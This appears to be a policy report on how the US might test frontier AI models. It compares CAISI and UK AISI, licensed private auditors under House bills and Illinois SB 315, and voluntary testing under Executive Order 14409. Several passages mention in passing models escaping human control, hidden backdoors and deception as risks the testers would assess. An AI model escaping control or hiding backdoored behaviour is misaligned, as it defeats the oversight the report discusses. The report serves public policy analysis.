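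CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the government, to provide knowledge its own staff lack. NIST says that evaluators from other agencies may take part in the tests and regularly give feedback through the group. This partly addresses Khan's worry about channels for sharing knowledge. The agreements with developers also allow testing in classified environments, but in June OpenAI was still asking the government to secure classified computers for CAISI.

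No developer or agency has to act on what CAISI finds. But Transformer writes that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led work on model alignment at OpenAI.

Testing frontier models is only part of its work. In March 2026 it agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI tools before agencies use them. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes plans for guidelines, checklists and hands-on tests in government offices.

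CAISI's position has become less settled since the summer. ABC News reported in November that it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent director, so the head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, which raised doubts about the centre's independence.

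### UK AISI

UK AISI has no more legal power than CAISI, and developers can withhold their models from it, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The two institutes have a memorandum of understanding to share research and tests.

The British institute has closer links to the rest of its government. Transformer reports that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulation. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Its interim director, who took over in September 2025, was previously a chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Such links don't require legislation, and they make it easier for testers to get secret information and to share their findings with ministers.

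Transformer also found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none from CAISI. The comparison is a little unfair to CAISI, because system cards would not show any classified findings.

### Money and staff

CAISI and UK AISI differ most obviously in funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in the previous two years. A separate $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. ABC News puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, and Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's $15 million. Both ratios imply that UK AISI's budget is $80 million to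 $90 million.

| | Dollars a year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 appropriation | up to 10 million | Roll Call |
| CAISI, 2026, with its share of the loan | 15 million | IFP |
| CAISI, request for 2027 | 27 million | NIST |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | 20 million | House Science Committee |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | 100 million | Office of Rep. Trahan |
| Cost of a "limited" CAISI | 26 million | IFP |
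| Cost of an "equipped" CAISI | 84 million | IFP |
| UK AISI | 80–90 million | implied by ABC News and Transformer |

The two bills would only authorise spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. In June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gave a slightly higher figure for the 2027 request, $28 million, and showed that Congress was still working on that year's budget. In November, a month into the new fiscal year, ABC News still gave CAISI's allocation as $10 million.

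IFP's "limited" CAISI would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards. The "equipped" version could do everything the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan assigns to CAISI, including frequent tests of foreign models and work with the intelligence agencies. IFP talked to leading evaluation organisations and compared its estimates with staffing at bodies such as UK AISI. It wants a bigger CAISI, so its estimates may be high, but the equipped version would cost about what Britain already spends.

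Official staff numbers are harder to compare because NIST's 93 AI posts in 2026 include work outside CAISI. The budget request would add 34 posts for CAISI, including ten scientists for research and evaluations and two specialists in offensive cyber operations. Transformer puts UK AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's.

### OpenAI's plan for CAISI

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress turn CAISI into the government's main institution for frontier AI in two stages. In the first, Congress would make CAISI permanent, define its powers and fund it properly. Its director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member. CAISI would get special powers to hire quickly and pay well, like those used for the CHIPS semiconductor manufacturing programme, and industry experts could serve there for limited periods. National security agencies would lend it staff and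 data.

The second stage would begin once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. The most capable models would then need a CAISI evaluation before public release. It would cover the model's abilities, its safeguards and the risk that remains with the safeguards on. The rules would state how much a model could change before it needed a new evaluation. Developers would have to publish the findings and their response, but CAISI could not block a release. Federal agencies would not use frontier systems that had skipped a recognised evaluation, so a developer that refused one would lose government business.

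Private testers would keep a role, with certification and possibly grants from CAISI. They would periodically examine things that a pre-release test may miss, such as powerful models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI prioritizes recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

In return, OpenAI asks Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks. In a later post, *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, it argued that no state can fully match the expertise, resources and access that testing demands. Khan accepts much of the design but worries that Congress could override state laws with one vote while the institute would take years to build, so companies could be under neither regime in the meantime.

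She also objects to OpenAI's deadline. If CAISI didn't finish an evaluation in the time allowed by law, the developer could release the model without penalty, even if the delay was caused by a shortage of staff or computers. Suppose CAISI had three teams that each needed 30 days per evaluation. They could test about 36 models a year, more than enough for five developers that each submitted six. But if all five submitted a model in the same week and the deadline was 30 days, two of the models could be released untested. Khan suggests giving the testers a limited extension instead. The American AI Security Act allows 30 extra days after the first 30, which would be enough to test all five models in this example. After that, it would also let the developer release the model if the government had not finished.

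Gottheimer and Lawler introduced that bill on 10 November. It would have a different agency, the National Security Agency, review the models under regulations that the Commerce Department would write. This choice fits the argument about secret knowledge, since the NSA already has the clearances and the classified computers. It fits the argument about public authority less well, because a spy agency can publish little of what it finds.

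Congress has enacted none of this. The AI Security and Innovation Act has gone furthest, winning approval from the House Science Committee in June by a vote of 29–0. It would do less than OpenAI wants. Testing would remain voluntary, CAISI would have no regulatory power, and the law would expire five years after enactment. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the new Congress convenes in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will press for rules on frontier models, but that divided government makes the scope and timing of those rules uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also found Congress's plans still unclear.

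### Pay, workload and missing methods

The practical objection to a government tester is that it cannot afford the people it needs. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that people who can test these models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Under the budget request, CAISI would pay its new scientists and cyber specialists about $144,000 or $169,000 a year. IFP assumed an average of $195,000 and thought senior researchers would need more.

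The House committee's bill could narrow the gap by letting the commerce secretary pay up to 15 experts as much as the law allows for the vice president. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, offered an amendment to remove the limit of 15 but withdrew it because he did not yet know what number was right. IFP estimates that each specialist would cost $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, the $52 million it assigns to CAISI's four main lines of work would pay for about 150 people, whom 15 well-paid experts could lead but not replace.

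Kratsios himself proposes "tours of duty". Some experts will accept lower pay for two years if the work is interesting and they can return to industry afterwards. Khan thinks a testing body will have to hire from the frontier companies anyway, because few people elsewhere have the expertise. But staff who expect to return to a developer have a reason not to offend it. She therefore wants rules that bar staff from working on their former employers' models and make them wait before returning to industry, and she notes that OpenAI's proposal includes neither rule. Staff on loan from other agencies would not have this problem, but IFP considers such loans a stopgap.

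Private auditors have to hire from the same small group of people as government institutes, so the pay gap does not obviously favour them. They can pay more, but only by charging developers more. UK AISI's size suggests that a government can hire a large staff if it decides to spend the money.

Khan's second worry is that CAISI would have to learn too many new jobs at once. It already does work for federal agencies and studies Chinese models. OpenAI would also have it test models, write standards, certify private assessors, coordinate with other agencies and governments, and work out how to measure self-improving AI. None of these fields is mature, and all of them need the same scarce experts. Khan thinks new agencies often disappoint this way.

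OpenAI anticipated the problem and proposed adding duties gradually, each with the staff and money it requires. That is sensible, but the plan does not specify who would decide that CAISI was ready for the second stage, or on what evidence. A developer that disliked compulsory testing could argue for years that CAISI was not ready. Obernolte cited a similar uncertainty when he withdrew his amendment to raise CAISI's authorised budget from $20 million to $100 million, saying that it was not yet possible to know exactly what the job would cost. Transformer instead attributed the withdrawal to a House rule that prevented the bill from authorising more than $20 million.

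The lack of agreed methods is the most serious of the three problems, because money will not solve it quickly. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure self-improvement or the danger that a model will escape human control, and that even tests for cyber and weapons risks lack agreed methods. IFP calls detecting backdoors (hidden behaviours planted in a model) an open research problem, but it expects the tests that testers already know how to build to run for many years before they need major updates. That seems doubtful for tests of ability, which stop being informative once models can complete nearly all of their tasks.

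Private testers would face the same gaps, so missing methods are a reason to introduce any compulsory testing slowly, whoever runs it. They also raise the question of how far a government institute should rely on developers. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measurements of self-improvement with the developers, who have most of the expertise and would supply much of the data. Khan warns that whoever defines the measurement in effect decides what counts as dangerous, and that government endorsement of an industry benchmark could be worse than a more modest institute without one. She would still let the companies take part, but wants CAISI to publish its methods, let independent researchers check them and keep the final say over their content.

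## The case for licensed private auditors

Many supporters of outside testing want the government to supervise private testers instead of doing most of the testing itself. A public body would license the testers, check their work and take licences away from bad ones. Bills in Congress call these testers independent verification organizations (IVOs).

One argument for IVOs is that they could grow faster than a government institute. CAISI cannot match private salaries and has to wait for Congress to set its budget, but a private auditor can hire as soon as its clients cover the cost. Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls private organisations "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" in *Frequently Asked Questions*, its guide to the first of two House proposals. Auditors could also specialise. Biology tests need virologists, cyber tests need skilled hackers, and tests for deception need people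 who know how developers train models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cites the industry's specialist expertise, greater capacity and competitive incentives as advantages.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has long promoted the IVO model, argues that any law naming particular tests would soon be out of date. It wants the law to set one goal, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and let licensed organisations compete to measure it better. Setting a goal is a good way to keep the law from becoming outdated. The argument for competition is weaker, because a developer choosing its own auditor may prefer a lenient one to a good one, and a handful of frontier developers could not support many rival firms.

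Supporters also want to depend less on one agency. The Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its evaluations in June 2026, and it would have had more trouble silencing several private organisations with a legal duty to report. But the licensing agency would still be a weak point, since a hostile administration could threaten licences or issue none. Trahan's staff would partly address this by letting state attorneys general receive the auditors' reports and sue developers, so enforcement would not depend entirely on the federal government.

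### Precedents in accounting and cloud security

American companies listed on a stock exchange must hire a private accounting firm to audit their accounts. The accounting profession largely supervised itself until the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms, writes auditing standards and inspects the firms' work. IVO supporters want something similar for AI. This history supports their case for a public supervisor, but it is also a warning about private auditors, because Enron had a large and respected one.

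Financial auditors also have advantages that AI auditors lack. They apply detailed accounting rules, and they can check a company's figures against invoices and bank statements from the time. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the more recent House bill a meaningful step forward, but warns that oversight begins too late without such records and truly independent verification. An auditor who arrives in July to check a January decision to release a model needs to know what the test scores were at the time, who saw them and who approved the release. If nobody wrote this down, the auditor has to rely on employees' memories.

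FedRAMP, the cloud-approval scheme that Khan compared with OpenAI's plan, is a second precedent. Its private assessors test a service against a published list of security controls, such as encryption of stored data. Officials then use the results to decide whether the government should accept the remaining risk. The House proposals would give private auditors more responsibility by having them also judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

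### The Great American AI Act draft

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its auditing rules would apply to companies that develop such models and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each would have one year from enactment to hire a licensed IVO and publish a framework of its own rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk.

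CAISI would issue the licences. An applicant would submit a plan setting out its tests and methods, how it would get a developer to correct problems, and how it would keep up with changes in the technology. Before granting a licence, CAISI's director would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. The director would have to revoke the licence if the auditor lost its independence, seriously departed from its plan or used obsolete methods. An auditor would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected.

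This gives the auditor unusual freedom. A financial auditor applies standards that others wrote, while an IVO would propose its own and ask CAISI to approve them. Using different methods would make auditors less likely to all miss the same danger. It would also make their results hard to compare, since two auditors could both call a model adequately protected and mean different things. To judge the auditors' plans, CAISI would need many of the experts that private auditing is supposed to spare it from hiring. The draft would let it convene expert panels for advice.

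The auditor would monitor the developer continuously and report to CAISI every six months. If the auditor learned something that invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it would have seven days to tell CAISI. The developer would then have another seven days to submit a response, accompanied by the auditor's signed opinion on whether it was good enough. CAISI could also order extra audits, for instance after a serious incident.

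Developers would have to give the auditor unredacted records and access to staff, systems and anything else it reasonably needed. They could impose narrow restrictions to protect trade secrets, but the auditor would have to disclose any important limit in its report. If developers complied, the auditor would have far more access than most outside testers have today.

#### What the auditor would judge

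The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own framework and whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The draft limits "catastrophic risk" to foreseeable and material risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a model that helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control.

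Safeguards would be good enough if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. In its simplest form, the test is

B > p × H,

where B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe and H is the harm it would do.

Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $30 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of a catastrophe is below 3% a year. An auditor who puts the chance at 1% expects $10 billion of harm a year and passes the model, while one who puts it at 5% expects $50 billion and fails it. Nobody can estimate the probability accurately enough to settle the disagreement.

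The standard could also be very lenient. In the example, a model with a 2% yearly chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster would pass. If its benefits doubled, it could pass with a yearly chance of nearly 6%. The model may endanger people who don't benefit from it, and the auditor would probably have to rely on the developer's own forecasts of the benefits. A private firm is badly placed to decide how much danger the public should accept in return for those benefits. Congress could avoid much of this problem by setting limits on the risk itself and leaving the auditor to judge whether a model stays within them.

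#### Penalties and immunity

A developer that failed to hire an auditor, denied an auditor access or misled CAISI about an audit could be fined up to $1 million a day. That is at most $365 million a year, or 0.7% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion a year. Courts could also order the developer to comply, which might matter more to a company of that size.

The draft does not list failing the audit as a violation. A developer would have to tell CAISI what it planned to do about the auditor's recommendations, but the draft does not clearly require the developer to carry them out. CAISI's regulations might add that requirement.

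Licensed auditors would be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. This immunity would help to attract auditors, because few firms could survive a claim for even a small share of a trillion-dollar disaster. It would also remove one of the main reasons for a private auditor to be careful, so ensuring careful audits would depend mostly on CAISI's threat to revoke the auditor's licence.

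#### The three-year override of state law

The draft would override state laws aimed specifically at developing AI models. It would keep laws on how people use AI and general laws on matters such as privacy and product liability. Trahan's staff say it would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into national standards. It would also override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

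The override and the auditing rules would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Since the first audits could start as late as a year after enactment, companies might face two years of audits in exchange for three years without most state rules on development. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was the best federal framework so far for frontier AI safety, but that the override, as written, made it worse than nothing (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). Some in the industry disliked the audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

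### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan reworked the draft over seven weeks and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more Republicans and two more Democrats as sponsors. In a release from Trahan's office carried by Capitol Releases, Bullock now called the act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still saw flaws.

The new bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), separates the two jobs that the draft gave to IVOs. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks. The auditor would need relevant experience but no licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

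Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether their safeguards were adequate, using the draft's comparison of benefits and risks, and would report at least every six months. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that about five companies would meet these thresholds.

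These thresholds measure a company's size, not the danger of its models. A new company that had spent $20 billion but earned only $4 billion over three years would not need an IVO, no matter how capable its model was. The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass another law if dangerous models became cheap to build.

Several other changes would make the audits more useful:

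- Developers would publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report. Under the draft, reports went to the government and were exempt from freedom-of-information requests.
- IVOs would have to examine the risks of models that a developer uses only internally.
- An IVO could hire specialists for parts of an assessment but would remain responsible for all of it.
- An IVO could keep its licence after a failure if it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

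The last change is sensible, because an auditor should not lose its licence just because a developer refuses to listen. The bill also gives the commerce secretary emergency powers over dangerous models, but Fathom wants the government to have more ways to make developers close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, rather than CAISI, would license the auditors. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates this post in a single line of its definitions. The under secretary would have to write rules for frameworks and auditors within 180 days, which would be hard without an established staff. CAISI already has staff who test models.

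The July bill would override fewer state laws than the draft. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for third-party auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says this clause is aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois.

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. Instead, on 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would preserve state laws that protect the public better than the federal law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Ten days later, she had not released the full text. Like the other House bills, the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first, and Democrats will then control the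 House committee that handles it.

### Illinois SB 315

Illinois already has an auditing law, Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 1 January 2028, they must have an independent third party check every year whether they follow their safety frameworks. The full reports go to the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency, and the public gets redacted summaries.

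No state other than Illinois requires yearly audits. New York requires only one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for its law to apply, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

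TechNet's objection applies more strongly to the federal bills. An auditor can check from records whether a company ran the biology tests it promised in its framework, but needs far more judgement to decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks. The objection still applies to some extent in Illinois, because a company could promise "appropriate" safeguards and leave the auditor to decide what that means. A company that wants an objective audit can avoid this problem by making specific promises, although it may then prefer to promise less.

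Whether the Illinois audits survive depends on which version of the FRONTIER Act passes, if any does. Illinois would require an audit of a developer with $600 million in annual revenue that has spent $800 million on AI over three years, but the federal bill would not, because the company's spending is below $1 billion. The July version could therefore end this company's only compulsory audit. The November version would keep the state audit if it counted as more protective, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that it is unclear who would decide.

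### Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions

Anthropic's June 2026 framework puts more weight on testing the models themselves than the House bills do. The IVOs in those bills would concentrate on the developer's framework, management and safeguards, and would test models as far as their approved plans required. Anthropic also treats private evaluators as a possible stopgap until a government agency can do the work.

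Under OpenAI's blueprint, private auditors would supplement CAISI's own pre-release tests by checking each year for dangers that those tests had missed. An error by a private auditor would do less damage under this plan than under the House bills, which do not require a government test before release. But OpenAI's plan also requires a much stronger CAISI, so it loses much of the advantage that supporters see in private auditing.

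| Scheme | Developers covered | Auditor | Timing | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | IVO licensed by CAISI | Every six months | Check compliance and judge safeguards |
| FRONTIER Act, upper tier | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | IVO licensed by the Commerce Department | At least every six months | Judge safeguards |
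| FRONTIER Act, middle tier | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Experienced third party without a licence | Yearly | Check compliance |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Independent third party | Yearly from 2028 | Check compliance |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Qualified evaluator | Engaged within six months of the law | Examine models and review the risk report |
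| OpenAI's blueprint | Developers of the most capable models | Assessor certified by CAISI | Yearly | Look for risks that release tests miss |

### Who could do the work

METR, Apollo Research and Irregular could each do parts of this work now. AVERI, a non-profit institute led by Miles Brundage, works on how to design audits of frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act's subcontracting rule would let a lead auditor hire METR or Apollo for their specialities and find biologists elsewhere.

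METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covers automated research. This comes close to what an IVO would do, since METR assessed the company's own argument about its risks. But an IVO would also have to judge the risks of weapons, cyberattacks, crime and loss of control, and watch for new evidence between reports. Its senior partner would have to certify that each report was accurate and left out nothing important. METR could limit itself to a careful opinion on one subject, but an IVO would have to judge a risk even if the methods for doing so were poor, though it could explain in the report how those methods limited its conclusions.

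The main objection to licensed auditing is that hardly any organisation is qualified to do all this. Anthropic concedes that a mature set of evaluators does not exist. The independence rules could leave even fewer qualified auditors, because many people who understand frontier models learned about them while working for developers.

Supporters reply that a legal duty would create the auditors. Few investors will pay to build a large auditing firm while its clients can cancel whenever they like, but more might if the law guaranteed demand. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how long the guarantee lasts. Under the June draft, a new firm could have counted on only about two years of business before the law expired.

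Demand also cannot produce experienced people quickly. If five developers each needed 15 full-time assessors, the auditors would have to find 75 skilled people, and in the first years many would probably come from METR, Apollo, CAISI and UK AISI. The country would then have more auditors but not much more expertise, and the government might have fewer people able to judge whether the auditors were any good.

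The House proposals deal with a shortage of auditors in different ways. The June draft required each large developer to hire a licensed auditor within a year, even if CAISI had licensed none by then. The FRONTIER Act would instead give the largest developers a year from the day the Commerce Department licensed the first IVO with room for a client. This is fairer to developers, but the department could postpone the duty indefinitely by never licensing anyone, and a single small IVO could start the one-year period for all five companies. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs, so Congress would at least learn of a shortage.

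Compliance audits should be much easier to staff. Accounting and consulting firms already know how to trace decisions through records, interview employees and check whether a company kept its promises. They would need some AI specialists, but far fewer than an IVO that had to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Illinois has given them until 2028 to prepare for this simpler job, and the White House accord asks six companies to hire auditors by the end of 2026. Both will provide early evidence on whether demand produces competent auditors.

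## The case for keeping testing voluntary

No federal law requires the six signatories of the White House accord to hire auditors, and the Trump administration has so far wanted to keep such audits voluntary. It invites developers to submit models for review but has refused to make release depend on the result. Defenders of this approach mostly object to mandatory testing, not to testing itself. The best known is David Sacks, an investor and former adviser to President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council.

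### Delay, China and immature methods

Sacks compares a testing agency to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the American licensing office known for its long queues. He wrote in August that "a DMV for AI" would leave models waiting for approval and "handicap the U.S. relative to China", which would not adopt the same constraints (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). In June, after the White House had asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, Sacks warned that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril" (Axios, 2026, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*).

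Delaying a model's release also delays its benefits. A hospital cannot use a model that finds software flaws to help repair its systems until it has access to the model. Even a month's delay matters to developers. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and he called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’: Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for reining in advanced AI*.

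How much a review would help China depends on what the developer can do while it waits. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and each release waits 30 days. If work on the next model continues during the review, every release comes 30 days later than it would have, and the lead falls to five months and stays there. But if the review also stops work on the next model, the developer loses another 30 days with each release, and the lead is gone after six releases. The argument that reviews help China is therefore strong against a review that keeps a developer from using its own model, and much weaker against one that only delays sales.

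Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, replies that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. That does not answer Sacks, because a labelling rule need not delay a frontier model by a month. Kahn has a better point about nuclear material, which the United States regulated fairly strictly while winning the Cold War.

Another objection is that nobody yet knows how to test these models well, so a law passed now would make companies keep using poor methods. A column in Semafor compared today's AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, and argued that the government was not hiding its testing method because it did not have one yet. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, told Axios that developers might "game" whatever benchmarks the rules relied on. Anthropic made a similar case against California's SB 1047 in 2024. This objection is a stronger argument against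 writing particular tests into a statute than against requiring testing at all, since the House bills would let examiners update their methods.

Constantin (2026) writes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of approval. Companies would be careful because they would have to pay for the harm their products did. Constantin notes that the European Union's strict liability rules take effect on 9 December. The advantage of liability is that officials don't have to guess the right tests beforehand. It should work fairly well for ordinary harms such as bad financial advice, which government institutes mostly don't test for. It works worst for the catastrophes that concern those institutes, because courts act only after the harm is done and no company could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster.

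*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks also asked why companies that want to slow down need the government's approval. They don't, and Anthropic's delay shows that one company can slow down alone. But a company that does so may lose customers to a less careful rival, which is why Amodei wants a law.

### The argument from regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that rules, or the officials who apply them, come to serve the companies they are supposed to control. Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking it since at least October 2025. When Amodei set out his plan for legislation in November 2026, Sacks again called it "regulatory capture" and wrote that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. The full argument goes roughly like this:

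1. Much of the cost of a test or an audit is the same for a small developer as for a large one.
2. Large developers already have the lawyers, security teams, technical staff and government contacts that certification requires. Start-ups would have to hire them.
3. Some start-ups therefore give up, sell themselves to a larger company or never begin.
4. The remaining companies know most about the models, so officials rely on them to design the tests, and the tests come to suit their products.
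5. The public ends up with less competition, and perhaps with tests that the large developers find easy to pass.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) makes the second point about OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and adds that open-source developers would have a much harder time than those three.

If a yearly review cost a hypothetical $20 million, a developer with $65 billion in annual revenue, roughly Anthropic's rate in August, would pay 0.03% of that revenue. A start-up with $100 million in annual revenue would pay 20%, which could easily put it out of business.

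Supporters of compulsory testing would exempt the start-up. Amodei replied to his critics in August that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, usually by exempting companies below a certain revenue or training cost. Such thresholds make the first three steps much less damaging. A review costing $20 million a year would take 4% of the revenue of a company just above a $500 million revenue threshold. It would add about 6% to the AI spending of a company just above the FRONTIER Act's lower spending threshold of $1 billion over three years. These costs are noticeable but unlikely to decide whether either company survives.

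Sacks doubts that the thresholds would stay narrow. In October he wrote that Anthropic's draft bill, which treats models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as frontier models, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is right that a fixed amount of computation gets cheaper every year. But Anthropic's June framework also required large AI revenue or research spending, so cheaper computing alone would not bring in a start-up.

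He also worries about the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses make for themselves. The June draft of the Great American AI Act counted fine-tuning towards a model's total computation and included all of a company's revenue, so a large retailer that adapted somebody else's frontier model might have counted as a frontier developer. Anthropic's framework avoids this by counting only money earned from AI or spent on AI research.

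Thresholds do nothing about the fourth step, in which officials depend on the companies for expertise. Anthropic argued in a March 2024 post that publicly owned testing capacity would make capture less likely. A public institute with its own experts and computers can design a test without asking the largest developers what it should measure. If taxpayers cover the cost, small developers also pay less. This is a sound argument for giving institutes more money, but public capacity only partly solves the problem, because institutes still hire from the frontier companies and OpenAI wants to help CAISI develop some of its measurements.

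Several of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could measure. They could record what a review costs companies of different sizes, how many days it adds to a release, and how many companies cross each threshold every year. Once the Illinois audits begin in 2028, they could also check whether companies hold their revenue just below $500 million, which would suggest that the law discourages growth. They would learn less from counting developers before and after the audits begin, because the price of computing already keeps most companies out.

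People who agreed on the measurements could still disagree about how much competition is worth giving up for a given reduction in risk. Sacks thinks AI is "too powerful to centralize" and says Amodei thinks it is too powerful to distribute. Someone who fears concentrated power more than a dangerous model could accept all of Amodei's factual claims and still prefer voluntary testing.

### Executive Order 14409

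The administration's main attempt at a voluntary scheme is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, he had planned to sign a draft on 21 May but dropped it hours beforehand, reportedly because Sacks had raised concerns. That draft would have given the government access to models up to 90 days before release, and the final order cut the period to 30 days.

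The order, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed several departments to create a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and to set a threshold on it. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting officials such as the national cyber director and the president's science adviser.

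A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. They would be organisations such as banks, hospitals and utilities that could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

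The developer may also refuse at any stage. The order expressly does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It sets no penalty for refusing and does not specify what should happen if the government finds something alarming. The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so the order would not cover a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological virus.

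The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that voluntary testing could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. It adds that storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems could attract attackers. Making testing compulsory would solve only the problem of developers declining to take part.

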